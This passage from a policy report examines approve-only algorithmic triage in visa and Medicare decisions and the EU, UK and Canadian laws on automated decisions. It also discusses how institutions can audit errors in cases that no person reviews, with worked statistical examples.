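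Refused applicants can go to court, but the sorting is hard to challenge there. *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023) concerned Chinook, a spreadsheet program that summarises files for officers and that IRCC does not class as AI. The Federal Court held that it had to judge whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of whether AI had helped to prepare it. An applicant therefore has to challenge the officer's reasons, and how the file reached the officer hardly matters.

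### What officers know about the sorting

Das and colleagues report that, according to the impact assessment, officers don't know the sorting rules and get no information about the system's analysis. This should prevent automation bias, since officers can't follow a score they don't see.

The department also trains officers not to refuse an application just because the tool did not approve it. This training would be pointless if officers could never tell which applications the tool had not approved. They probably can, because if a file's eligibility is still undecided, the tool did not approve it.

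In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians left more conditions untreated when the algorithm deferred, even with a similar reminder. Visa officers make a different kind of decision, so the result may not apply to them, but it is a reason to doubt that training alone is enough.

An officer has some reason to become more suspicious of these files. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants meet the rules and the tool correctly approves 500 of them. Officers then assess eligibility for the other 500, of whom 300 meet the rules, so the share of good applications among those they assess falls from 80% to 60%. This is the prevalence effect again. IRCC's account is consistent with it, stating that officers still approve most non-routine cases in a sister system that handles extensions of stay.

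If the tool did not approve an applicant because of a thin travel history, an officer who marks the applicant down for both that history and the missing approval counts the same evidence twice. This mistake is an example of correlation neglect, which means treating related pieces of evidence as if they were independent.

### The UK tool that set the level of scrutiny

The UK's Home Office, which runs immigration, used software to rate applications for entry visas, and officials then made every decision. From 2015 or earlier, its "streaming tool" rated each application red, amber or green, as Euronews (2020) reported.

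The rating determined how officials decided each application. People with nationalities on a "suspect" list got higher risk scores, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). Officials examined their applications more intensively and with more scepticism, and took longer to decide them. This is one side's account, because lawyers from Monckton Chambers represented the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), the charity that sued.

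The charity argued that the tool broke the Equality Act 2010 and was irrational under common law, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains. On 3 August 2020 the government's lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool pending a redesign. It stopped on 7 August but rejected the claim of discrimination, according to HuffPost UK. In the meantime officials would sort most applications by individual facts such as previous travel, without considering nationality. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office promised a new process by 30 October, with assessments of its effects on equality and data protection.

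No court ruled on the tool, so the case sets no precedent. It does show that having a person make every decision is a weak safeguard if that person sees whom the algorithm has flagged as suspect.

A rating of this kind can also appear to confirm itself. Applicants of two nationalities may break visa rules equally often, but if officials search the red files harder, they will find more faults there and refuse more people. Anyone who then checks the ratings against refusals will conclude that red applicants were riskier, and if refusals feed into the next version of the list, the gap will persist.

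Canada's tool, by contrast, gives officers no rating, but it can still reproduce an old bias because it learns from past decisions. If officers used to doubt applicants from one country more than their files justified, a model that predicts officers' approvals will class fewer of those applicants as routine.

### WISeR: prior authorisation in Medicare

The United States began a larger experiment with the same asymmetry in 2026. Original Medicare is the part of the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people in which the government pays doctors directly. It has rarely required prior authorisation, meaning approval before a treatment. On 1 January, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, introduced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model covers services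 that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators, and will run until the end of 2031.

Private technology companies review requests for Medicare coverage under the rules in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, but approvals need no human review, so software may approve requests alone. An approval is provisional because Medicare can still reject the later claim if the paperwork is wrong. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

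Doctors can get a quick automatic approval only if they submit a request first. They can also skip the request, treat the patient and send in the bill, but a clinician then reviews the claim before payment, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*.

CMS was also considering a routing rule based on the doctor instead of the case. Doctors with at least 90% of their requests approved would be exempt from both kinds of review until a periodic check of their claims found problems.

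The rule on refusals does not specify what the clinician sees. CMS describes the review as confirming that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria. If the clinician sees that the software has marked the case for refusal, that mark serves as advice and creates a risk of automation bias. A clinician who read the file without the software's finding would be a stronger check.

### Paying reviewers for refusals

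This check is more important because of how the contractors are paid. They earn nothing directly for an approval, but for a valid refusal CMS pays them a share of what the treatment would have cost, based on average spending in the region and adjusted for the contractor's accuracy and speed. The firms that normally process Medicare claims are instead paid for the cost of their reviews, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains.

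To illustrate the incentive with invented figures, suppose an automatic approval costs a contractor $5, while a refusal costs $40 in clinician time but earns $150 if it stands. Refusing is then the better financial choice if the refusal has more than about a 23% chance of standing.

CMS has several measures to counter the contractor's incentive to refuse treatment. It pays only once per patient for each service, however often the doctor resubmits, and the contractor bears the cost of every extra review. CMS takes the payment back if a refusal is overturned on appeal. It also audits decisions and can cut a contractor's pay or end the contract. But if a patient who needed the injection gives up and no one appeals, the contractor earns as much as it would for refusing someone who didn't need it, unless an audit happens to pick that case.

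### The first months of WISeR

The best evidence on results comes from a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised in the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*. The researchers used health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after it.

| Change in use, relative to other states | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
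|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −21% | −9% |
| Other services in the programme | −21% | −18% |

Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no decline, which suggests that WISeR, rather than some other change in those states, caused the fall. The researchers could not tell whether the care patients went without was wasteful or necessary. They suggest the effect shrank because the process improved, doctors learned to meet the requirements, or both.

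The study also provides little evidence about triage. These services did not previously need prior authorisation, so the study compares requiring it with not requiring it. To measure the software's effect, CMS would have to compare WISeR with prior authorisation by clinicians alone.

Internal records show that the programme started badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained them by suing CMS. Its article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) concluded from about the first 1,000 pages that WISeR had caused widespread delays and denials, with reports of harm to patients. The group is a critic of the programme, but other reporting describes similar problems. *Delays, tech failures abound in CMS' WISeR AI prior auth pilot* (Muoio, 2026) found delayed approvals and miscommunication in the same records. *His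 Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reported a wait of 83 days and 5,944 denials, though that count does not show how many denials were wrong.

CMS's own letters to four of the six contractors are harder to dismiss. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the ones from the first three months.

| Contractor | State | CMS's complaint |
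|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the agreed three |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denial |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults that it said did not affect clinical review.

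Only the complaint about denial patterns concerns the step that the clinician rule covers. The other failures were delays and missing letters. While a decision is delayed, the patient goes without approval and no clinician has to refuse the treatment. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took between four and eight weeks, although patients used to have the whole procedure within about two. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous".

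In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. It reasoned that the new process could affect which claims Medicare pays. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the rule. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but the bill stalled. A temporary spending law funds WISeR until 11 December 2026, so Congress will soon have another chance to stop it.

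### Does approve-only automation protect the people it passes over?

Canada and Medicare both let software approve cases but allow only people to refuse them. A wrong approval costs the government some money or admits a visitor it should have refused, while a wrong refusal harms one person, who deserves to have someone look at the case. If officers treated the remaining cases exactly as before, nobody would be more likely to be wrongly refused than if people decided every case.

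However, the benefits may be very uneven. Suppose two nationalities each have 1,000 applicants who deserve a visa. The tool approves 600 from the first and 200 from the second. Officers wrongly refuse 10% of the deserving applicants whose files they assess.

| Wrong refusals among 1,000 deserving applicants | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Officers assess everyone | 100 | 100 |
| With the tool, officers as careful as before | 40 | 80 |
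| With the tool, officers wrongly refuse 15% instead of 10% | 60 | 120 |

In the second row everyone gains, but members of the second group are twice as likely as members of the first to be wrongly refused, even though the tool refuses nobody. If officers grow more suspicious of files without an automatic approval, as in the third row, the second group is worse off than with no tool. That group's benefit disappears if the error rate rises by two and a half points, to 12.5%.

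Nobody has published the error rates that would place Canada in this table. IRCC diverts some files for full review to test whether the tool approves the right people, but this does not show how officers treat the applicants the tool does not approve. The department could learn that by comparing officers' decisions on similar non-routine files before and after it introduced the tool.

Triage can also shorten or lengthen the wait for people whom the tool passes over. If officers spend the time they save on complex files, these people get decisions sooner too, which is IRCC's stated aim. If the government cuts staff instead, they may wait as long as before, or longer. Das and colleagues found Reddit posts from applicants harmed by the wait itself, including someone who needed their parents' help before a baby arrived in November. The impact assessment had rated the system's effect on people's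 rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The posts come from people who chose to write about their problems, so they don't show how common the harm is.

An approve-only tool may also work alongside others that flag suspicious applications. Since 2023 IRCC has used a program that finds patterns in confirmed cases of fraud and uses them to pick applications for extra verification. The department keeps the program's output from the officers who decide, so that they don't refuse someone merely because a computer flagged the file. This is better than the British arrangement, where officials could see the colour. Still, the program can make a visa harder to get for applicants whose files it selects for extra checks, even though it doesn't refuse them.

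### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Several legal systems give people extra rights when a machine decides about them, so it matters whether a triaged decision counts as automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

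In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" seems to give any organisation that has a person sign off. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender had refused credit to an applicant known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA to explain its data. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision.

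The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes, it relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Once the score counts as the decision, the other two conditions are easy to meet, since a computer produces the score and losing a loan is a significant effect. Verfassungsblog (2023) and the law firm TLT both point to a second argument, about a gap in protection. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22 to explain a score that in practice decided the matter.

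According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so organisations must comply even if nobody complains.

The court set no percentage for "draws strongly", so whether Article 22 applies depends on how staff use the scores in practice. The test is about who really makes the decision, not how good it is, so an office whose staff give good scores too little weight is less likely to fall under Article 22 than one whose staff use them well.

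The answer can also differ between low and high scores. A bank may refuse nearly everyone with a low score but examine people with high scores closely before it lends. The score would then count as the decision only for people with low scores.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The change would also let them rely on the exception for contracts even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

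### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in February 2026 new rules from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

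The Act permits most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them respond, and gives them a way to get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health, religion and ethnic origin. Nationality does not count as sensitive data, so a tool like the Home Office's would not automatically fall under the tighter limits, although nationality can be a proxy for ethnic origin.

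The British test depends on whether human involvement was "meaningful", much as the EU test depends on whether the decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling, but it does not bind them, because the EU court gave it after the UK had left. The two tests could give different results where one company produces a score and another acts on it. EU law can treat the score as a decision by the first company, while the British wording focuses on whether anyone was meaningfully involved in the final decision.

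### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers technology that either assists or replaces the judgement of the person deciding. Because it is not limited to "solely" automated decisions, a department must still follow it when an officer signs the decision.

The directive's safeguards depend on an impact level from 1 to 4. At levels 1 and 2, a system may decide without direct human involvement, while at levels 3 and 4 a person must make the final decision. The visitor-visa system is at level 2, so the directive would allow more automation than IRCC uses. IRCC's promise that only officers refuse applications is its own policy.

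The levels may be too coarse to separate quite different systems. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) lists the seven assessments the department had published by then, all at level 2. The systems assessed include the visitor-visa tool, the program that looks for patterns of fraud, and a scheme for Ukrainians in which software could give final approval.

The directive also leaves some triage tools unassessed. IRCC states that it needs no impact assessment for a tool that neither makes nor recommends a decision, so it has not done one for the tool that assigns study-permit applications to officers. It has done one for the visitor-visa sorter because that tool is part of a system that also approves applicants. The same rule might have exempted the UK's streaming tool, which officially made no decisions, but its defenders would have had to argue that a red rating was not a recommendation either.

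### One office under three laws

Suppose a visa office uses software that approves some applications, shows officers a risk score for others, and passes the rest to officers without any output. The table gives the likely result under each law. No court has ruled on a system of exactly this kind.

| Case | EU: Article 22 after SCHUFA | UK: 2025 Act | Canada: Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm approved it | Solely automated | Solely automated | Covered |
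| The algorithm advised an officer | Automated if the officer draws strongly on the score | Automated if the officer's involvement is not meaningful | Covered |
| The algorithm passed it over | Normally a human decision | Normally a human decision | Covered if the sorting is part of a system that makes or recommends decisions |

People in the first row have the strongest European rights but the least use for them, because hardly anyone contests an approval. In Canada's actual process, an officer still makes the final decision after the tool approves eligibility. The tool's approval might still count as a decision under the EU test if officers almost always accept it.

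Whether decisions in the second row count as automated depends on practice. An officer who weighs a score along with an interview, as the Wisconsin judge could weigh a risk score along with a hearing, is probably making the decision. If an insurer's clinician confirms nearly every refusal that software proposes, the decision is probably automated, at least in the EU. A rule like WISeR's, which requires a clinician to review every refusal, would not settle the question in the EU without evidence of how often the clinicians disagree with the software.

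The last row is the hardest for people whom the tool does not automatically approve. They could try to extend the SCHUFA reasoning and argue that not getting automatic approval was itself the decision. That argument might succeed if officers then refused nearly all such cases, but it would fail if officers approved most of them, even if suspicion had led to more wrong refusals. Applicants would then have to rely on other law, as JCWI did when it based its case on discrimination and irrationality.

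Applicants can use any of these routes only if they know that an algorithm sorted their files. In Canada, people who face a refusal or a long delay often cannot tell whether one did, according to the Prince Albert Daily Herald.

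## Who is answerable, and how errors in unreviewed cases are found

The European rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision. Someone harmed by a wrong decision may care more about who could have prevented it. Under triage, that is often a person who never saw the case but chose the rule that determined who would see it.

### Four kinds of error

Imagine a clinic that uses software to assess photographs of moles. The software clears some patients by itself, shows a dermatologist its assessment of others, and passes the rest to the dermatologist without comment. The table lists four ways the clinic can mishandle a melanoma, and what each party could have done to prevent the error.

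| Error | Dermatologist | Whoever set the threshold | Developer | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software clears the mole by itself and is wrong | Nothing, having never seen the photograph | Require a higher score before the software clears a mole | Train a more accurate model | Review a sample of cleared moles |
| The software advises "benign" and the dermatologist agrees | Overrule the advice | Withhold advice at uncertain scores | Calibrate the score | Have dermatologists record their own opinion first |
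| The software gives no output and the dermatologist misses the melanoma | Recognise it | Give such moles to the software, if it does better on them | Explain what an abstention means | Provide time, training or a second reader |
| The mole goes to whichever of the two is more likely to misjudge it | Nothing | Compare both error rates and move the threshold | Supply a score that predicts errors well | Measure how often its own staff are wrong |

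A routing error is hard to spot because it looks like one of the other three. Either the software or the dermatologist gives the wrong answer, and people naturally look for the fault there. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the routing was wrong. In the 1,000-case example, it was right to send the 700 easy cases to the algorithm even though it makes 14 errors on them, because people would have made 49.

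Now suppose the office has a backlog and moves the threshold so that the algorithm also takes 150 of the hard cases. Total errors rise from 74 to 89, even though the algorithm and the staff are as accurate on each kind of case as before. Only the person who moved the threshold could have prevented the 15 extra errors. An investigator who reads the files one at a time will find the mistakes made by the algorithm and the staff, but nothing in any file will show that 15 of them came from moving the threshold.

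Choosing a confidence threshold also means choosing how much worse an error is than a referral to a person. Under Chow's rule, an office that lets software decide whenever its confidence is at least 90% treats a wrong decision as ten times as bad as a referral. At 99%, it treats a wrong decision as a hundred times as bad. The office can use statistics to estimate how many errors to expect at each threshold, but how many hours of staff time to spend on sparing one applicant a wrongful refusal is a policy decision that somebody should have to defend.

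The developer is a poor choice to own the threshold, since it bears little of the harm from a wrong decision and may profit from higher coverage. Frontline staff can't own it because they see only the cases that reach them. The owner needs to be a named person inside the institution who sees the error rates on both sides of the threshold, can change it, and controls enough of the budget to pay for the extra reviews a stricter one requires. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, includes documented roles, responsibilities and escalation procedures. It has no item on who sets the threshold, so an institution could satisfy every item without assigning that responsibility.

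### Oversight in name only

Many governments rely on the person who signs the decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. A token human sign-off is enough to avoid a ban on solely automated decisions. Staff with real discretion tend to follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones. Documents calling for meaningful human input do not define it. The measures they suggest, such as explaining the algorithm's output, often fail to help people spot its errors and sometimes make people trust the algorithm more.

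Green objects to some guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding, because it encourages people to overrule the algorithm, which usually makes decisions worse. An agreement rate is also hard to interpret. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that rates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If the system was right 95% of the time, officers with perfect judgement would have agreed with it that often, but so would officers who never read the file and overruled one recommendation in twenty at random.

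Green's second complaint is that an agency can adopt a poor tool, point to the human check as a safeguard, and then hold the human responsible when the tool fails. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. But the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

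In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, a stuck valve had led the operators to believe there was too much water, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the filters.

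Sometimes the institution prevents its staff from intervening. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers were officially allowed to change a category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

### Does triage put attention where it counts?

A defender of triage can reply that these critics typically have in mind a different job, in which the overseer sees an algorithm's answer on every case and has to notice the few bad ones. Green himself points out that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Under selective automation without advice, people only have to make decisions, and only on the cases where they are most useful.

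The fact-checking experiment supports this reply, because selective automation without advice was more accurate than full advice and took about a third of the human time. The German screening data also support it, since double reading of the scans tagged "normal" took about 170 hours for every cancer found.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, triage sends people the cases where the algorithm's score is uncertain, and those are not always the cases it gets wrong. An algorithm that mistakes a chest tube for the disease makes its errors with high confidence, so a confidence threshold keeps them out of human review. The EDPS's list of flawed assumptions about oversight includes the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases. Second, people may judge a case differently because the algorithm left it to them, as the clinicians in Jabbour's study did when they missed more treatments after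 the algorithm abstained.

Triage can also worsen the problem of blame. In the 1,000-case example, people working alone make errors on 10.9% of cases. Once the algorithm takes the easy cases, their error rate rises to 20%. They are no worse at any kind of case, and the office makes 35 fewer errors overall. The algorithm errs on 2% of its own cases. A manager who compares 20% with 2% may conclude that the staff are the weak point and automate the remaining cases, on which the algorithm would be wrong 30% of the time.

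Green's criticism therefore applies strongly to staff who check recommendations, and less to staff who decide cases afresh. Covered cases have no human overseer, so the question of how well one performs doesn't arise. Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before they use it. For selective automation, that justification would have to include the routing rule and the errors the agency expects in both the automated cases and those sent to staff.

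### What Article 14 asks of cases nobody sees

The EU's AI Act has its own rule on human oversight, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to

- understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies
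- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation
- stop it safely

The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

Article 14 does not require a person to look at every case. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This special rule suggests that other high-risk systems may act on some cases without a person confirming each one.

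The other requirements on the list are still hard to meet under selective automation. Overseers who see none of the covered cases can't monitor the system for wrong decisions or override a decision they don't know about. They can reverse one afterwards, but only if the person affected complains or someone checks the case, and reversal does little for a patient whose melanoma has spread. The natural way to comply is therefore to review a sample of covered cases regularly, provide a quick route for complaints, and give someone the power to halt the system. This is an interpretation of the text, and the Court of Justice has final authority over what it means.

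Human involvement makes Article 22 of the GDPR less relevant, but the same is not true of the AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Article 14 can therefore apply to a system that only advises on some cases as easily as to one that automates them. The draft guidelines are not binding, and separate guidance on the requirements for high-risk systems is still to come.

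None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law regulates. Some systems already in use also have a grace period. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready to assess compliance.

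### Why errors in covered cases stay hidden

When a person decides a case wrongly, they may have second thoughts or a colleague may notice. When software decides a case without review, nobody is there to catch the error. It may surface later, as when a cancer missed at screening is diagnosed before the next mammogram, but many decisions have no routine follow-up like mammograms. For example, after software approves an insurance claim, nobody checks whether the claim was genuine unless something prompts an investigation.

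In other cases, the decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcome for some cases. This is why the bail and visa records discussed earlier provide little evidence about accuracy.

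Suppose a lender's software approves 800 of 1,000 applications and refuses 200, and 40 of the approved borrowers default. The error rate among approvals is 5%, but the lender's records are consistent with any overall error rate from 4% to 24%. The rate is 4% (40 errors in 1,000 decisions) if all the refusals were correct, and 24% (240 errors) if all the refused applicants would have repaid.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns against filling the gap by assuming that refused applicants resemble approved ones with the same score when people made the past decisions, because those people often used information that the records leave out. For example, a judge might release a high-risk defendant because a relative in court offers to supervise him. The released defendants then do better than detained ones with the same score would have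 done, and an algorithm trained on them will underestimate the risk.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that without further assumptions, researchers can get only a range, as in the loan example. To get a single figure, they need to assume that whether an outcome is visible depends only on facts in the record, and that every kind of case has some chance of a visible outcome. A fixed threshold for automatic refusals breaks the second assumption, because no applicant below it gets a loan.

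The lender could fix this by approving a few refused applicants at random. If it lends to 20 of the 200 and 12 repay, it can estimate that about 120 of the refusals were wrong, though with so few loans the true number could easily be 80 or 150. The lender would lose money on the other eight loans. A court could hardly release defendants it considers dangerous just to measure its errors, so some of these errors will stay unmeasured.

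### How many clean reviews are enough

An audit sample can find errors in unreviewed cases if a reviewer can still establish the right answer. German tax law requires such a sample. Since 2017, tax offices have been able to assess returns fully automatically, with officials checking those the software flags as risky, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. Section 88 of the Fiscal Code, reproduced in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence*, also requires the offices to send "a sufficient number" of randomly selected cases to officials for a full review. Officials must be able to select further cases themselves, and the offices must regularly check that the system works.

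The law doesn't say what number is sufficient, but arithmetic can help. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small error rates, the bound is about 3 / n, the same rule of thumb used earlier for the eye images.

| Random reviews, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors this still allows in 100,000 cases |
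|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

An office that reviews 3,000 cases and finds no errors can't rule out an error rate of one in 1,000. To show that the software errs in no more than one case in 10,000, the office needs to review about 30,000 cases without finding an error.

Even software with a true error rate of one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, will fail that test 78% of the time by making at least one error in a sample of 30,000. If the office finds one error, it needs about 47,000 reviews in total to reach the same bound.

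A small audit can easily miss a real problem. In PRAIM, a breast screening study, radiologists found about 17 cancers per 100,000 scans that the software had tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800. If a hospital had left such scans unread and audited 3,000 of them, it would have had a 60% chance of finding no cancer.

The precision of an error estimate depends on the number of cases reviewed, not the percentage. The EDPS checklist instead suggests a fixed sampling rate and gives 10% as an example. At that rate, an office with 3,000 cases would review 300, which can show only that the error rate is below about 1%. An office with a million cases would review 100,000, which is more than most offices need.

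Small groups need separate samples. If a group makes up 2% of covered cases, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 60 cases from that group. Even if reviewers find no errors in those 60, the group's error rate could still be nearly 5%, fifty times the upper bound for all covered cases.

The EDPS also recommends more scrutiny for risky or low-confidence cases. This finds more errors per hour of review, but the office has to weight the results by the size of each group to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose software decides 90,000 cases with high confidence and 10,000 near the threshold, and reviewers check 1,000 of each. They find two errors among the high-confidence cases and 30 among the others. That suggests about 180 errors in the first group and 300 in the second, or 0.48% overall. Without weighting, 32 errors in 2,000 reviews would give a rate of 1.6%. An office that checked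 only the cases near the threshold would miss the roughly 180 errors among the high-confidence cases.

### When the reviewer is less accurate than the algorithm

All these figures assume that reviewers are always right, but an office automates its easy cases because the algorithm does better on them than people do. In the 1,000-case example, the algorithm gets 98% of easy cases right and people get 93%. If their errors are independent and every question has a yes-or-no answer, a reviewer will disagree with the algorithm on about 87 of every 1,000 easy cases, and the reviewer will be wrong in about 69 of those. An office that counts every disagreement as the algorithm's error will estimate an error rate of 8.7% when the true rate is 2%.

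Ordinary staff can flag possible errors, but someone more reliable, such as a panel or a specialist with more information, has to settle the disagreements. The first reviewer shouldn't see the algorithm's answer, because automation bias would make the audit results look better than they should. IRCC (2023) describes monitoring whether officers reach the same positive eligibility decisions as its rule-based sorting tools. This can reveal a tool that is much more lenient than officers, but not a mistake that both make.

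Reviewers can also lose concentration when errors are rare. Airport security screeners face a similar problem, so software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of bags and then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends the same approach for people who oversee algorithms. An office could also use planted errors to correct its audit. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, they probably miss about a fifth of real ones, so a bound of 0.1% on the error rate should become roughly 0.125%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the corrected bound would still be too low.

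### Sending some cases down the other path

By the time an audit finds an error, the harm may already have happened. The office can instead withhold a small random share of covered cases from the algorithm and let people decide them as part of their normal work. Staff who don't know which cases these are will treat them like any others, which gives a more realistic measure of their accuracy on easy cases than a special exercise would. Deciding these cases also keeps staff in practice.

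Sending covered cases to people takes time and, if the algorithm is better at these cases, lowers accuracy. With the figures from the 1,000-case example, an office that sent people 2% of its 70,000 covered cases a year would make about 70 more errors on those 1,400 cases. It could avoid most of these errors by also running the algorithm on those cases, without showing people its answers, and getting another opinion when the two answers differ.

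Checking the cases left to people takes less work than checking the automated ones. The office can record what the algorithm would have decided on these cases, without showing anyone the result or acting on it. If the algorithm turns out to be right more often than staff on some of them, the threshold is sending too many cases to people. This doesn't solve the selective labels problem, though, because when an officer refuses an application, the office still can't see what would have happened if it had been approved.

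The office has to choose at random which cases to send down the path that triage didn't assign, and it has to know each case's probability of being chosen. It can then estimate the error rate, as long as a reviewer or a later outcome establishes the right answer. Cases that staff pick because they look odd can reveal new kinds of error, but they can't be used to estimate how common errors are.

### Logs and running totals

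To tell a routing error from other errors, an investigator has to know how the case was routed. The EDPS checklist includes decision logs, records of every override, and regular audits of both. Under triage, each log entry should also include the score, the threshold in force that day, the model version, the route, and whether a person saw the algorithm's output. Without a record of the threshold, nobody can later work out whether a case would have reached a person under last month's rule.

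Coverage is the easiest figure to track because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. If an office has 10,000 cases a week and coverage is normally 70%, chance alone will rarely move it by more than about one percentage point. A jump to 75% with the same threshold means either the cases or the scores have changed, and the office can investigate before any outcomes are known. Stable coverage is only weak evidence that the algorithm is still accurate, since its accuracy can fall without its confidence falling.

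Offices should also track coverage and error by group, because an average can hide poor results for one group. This may require data on ethnicity or health that they would normally avoid collecting. The European Parliament and Council partly addressed this problem in the 2026 amendments. Permission to use such data to detect and correct bias used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, and now also covers the organisations that use them, as well as other AI systems. The use must be exceptional and strictly necessary. One example in the regulation is tools that score applications for public permits, where bias can shut some groups out of a service.

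### Changing the threshold or the model

An audit result applies to one model, one threshold and one mix of cases. In PRAIM the supplier replaced the models three times in about 20 months, so each version lasted roughly five months. If a hospital had needed a year to collect 30,000 clean reviews, most of them would have been of versions it no longer used. Some results may still apply if the new version gives nearly the same answers on old cases, but the office has to check this.

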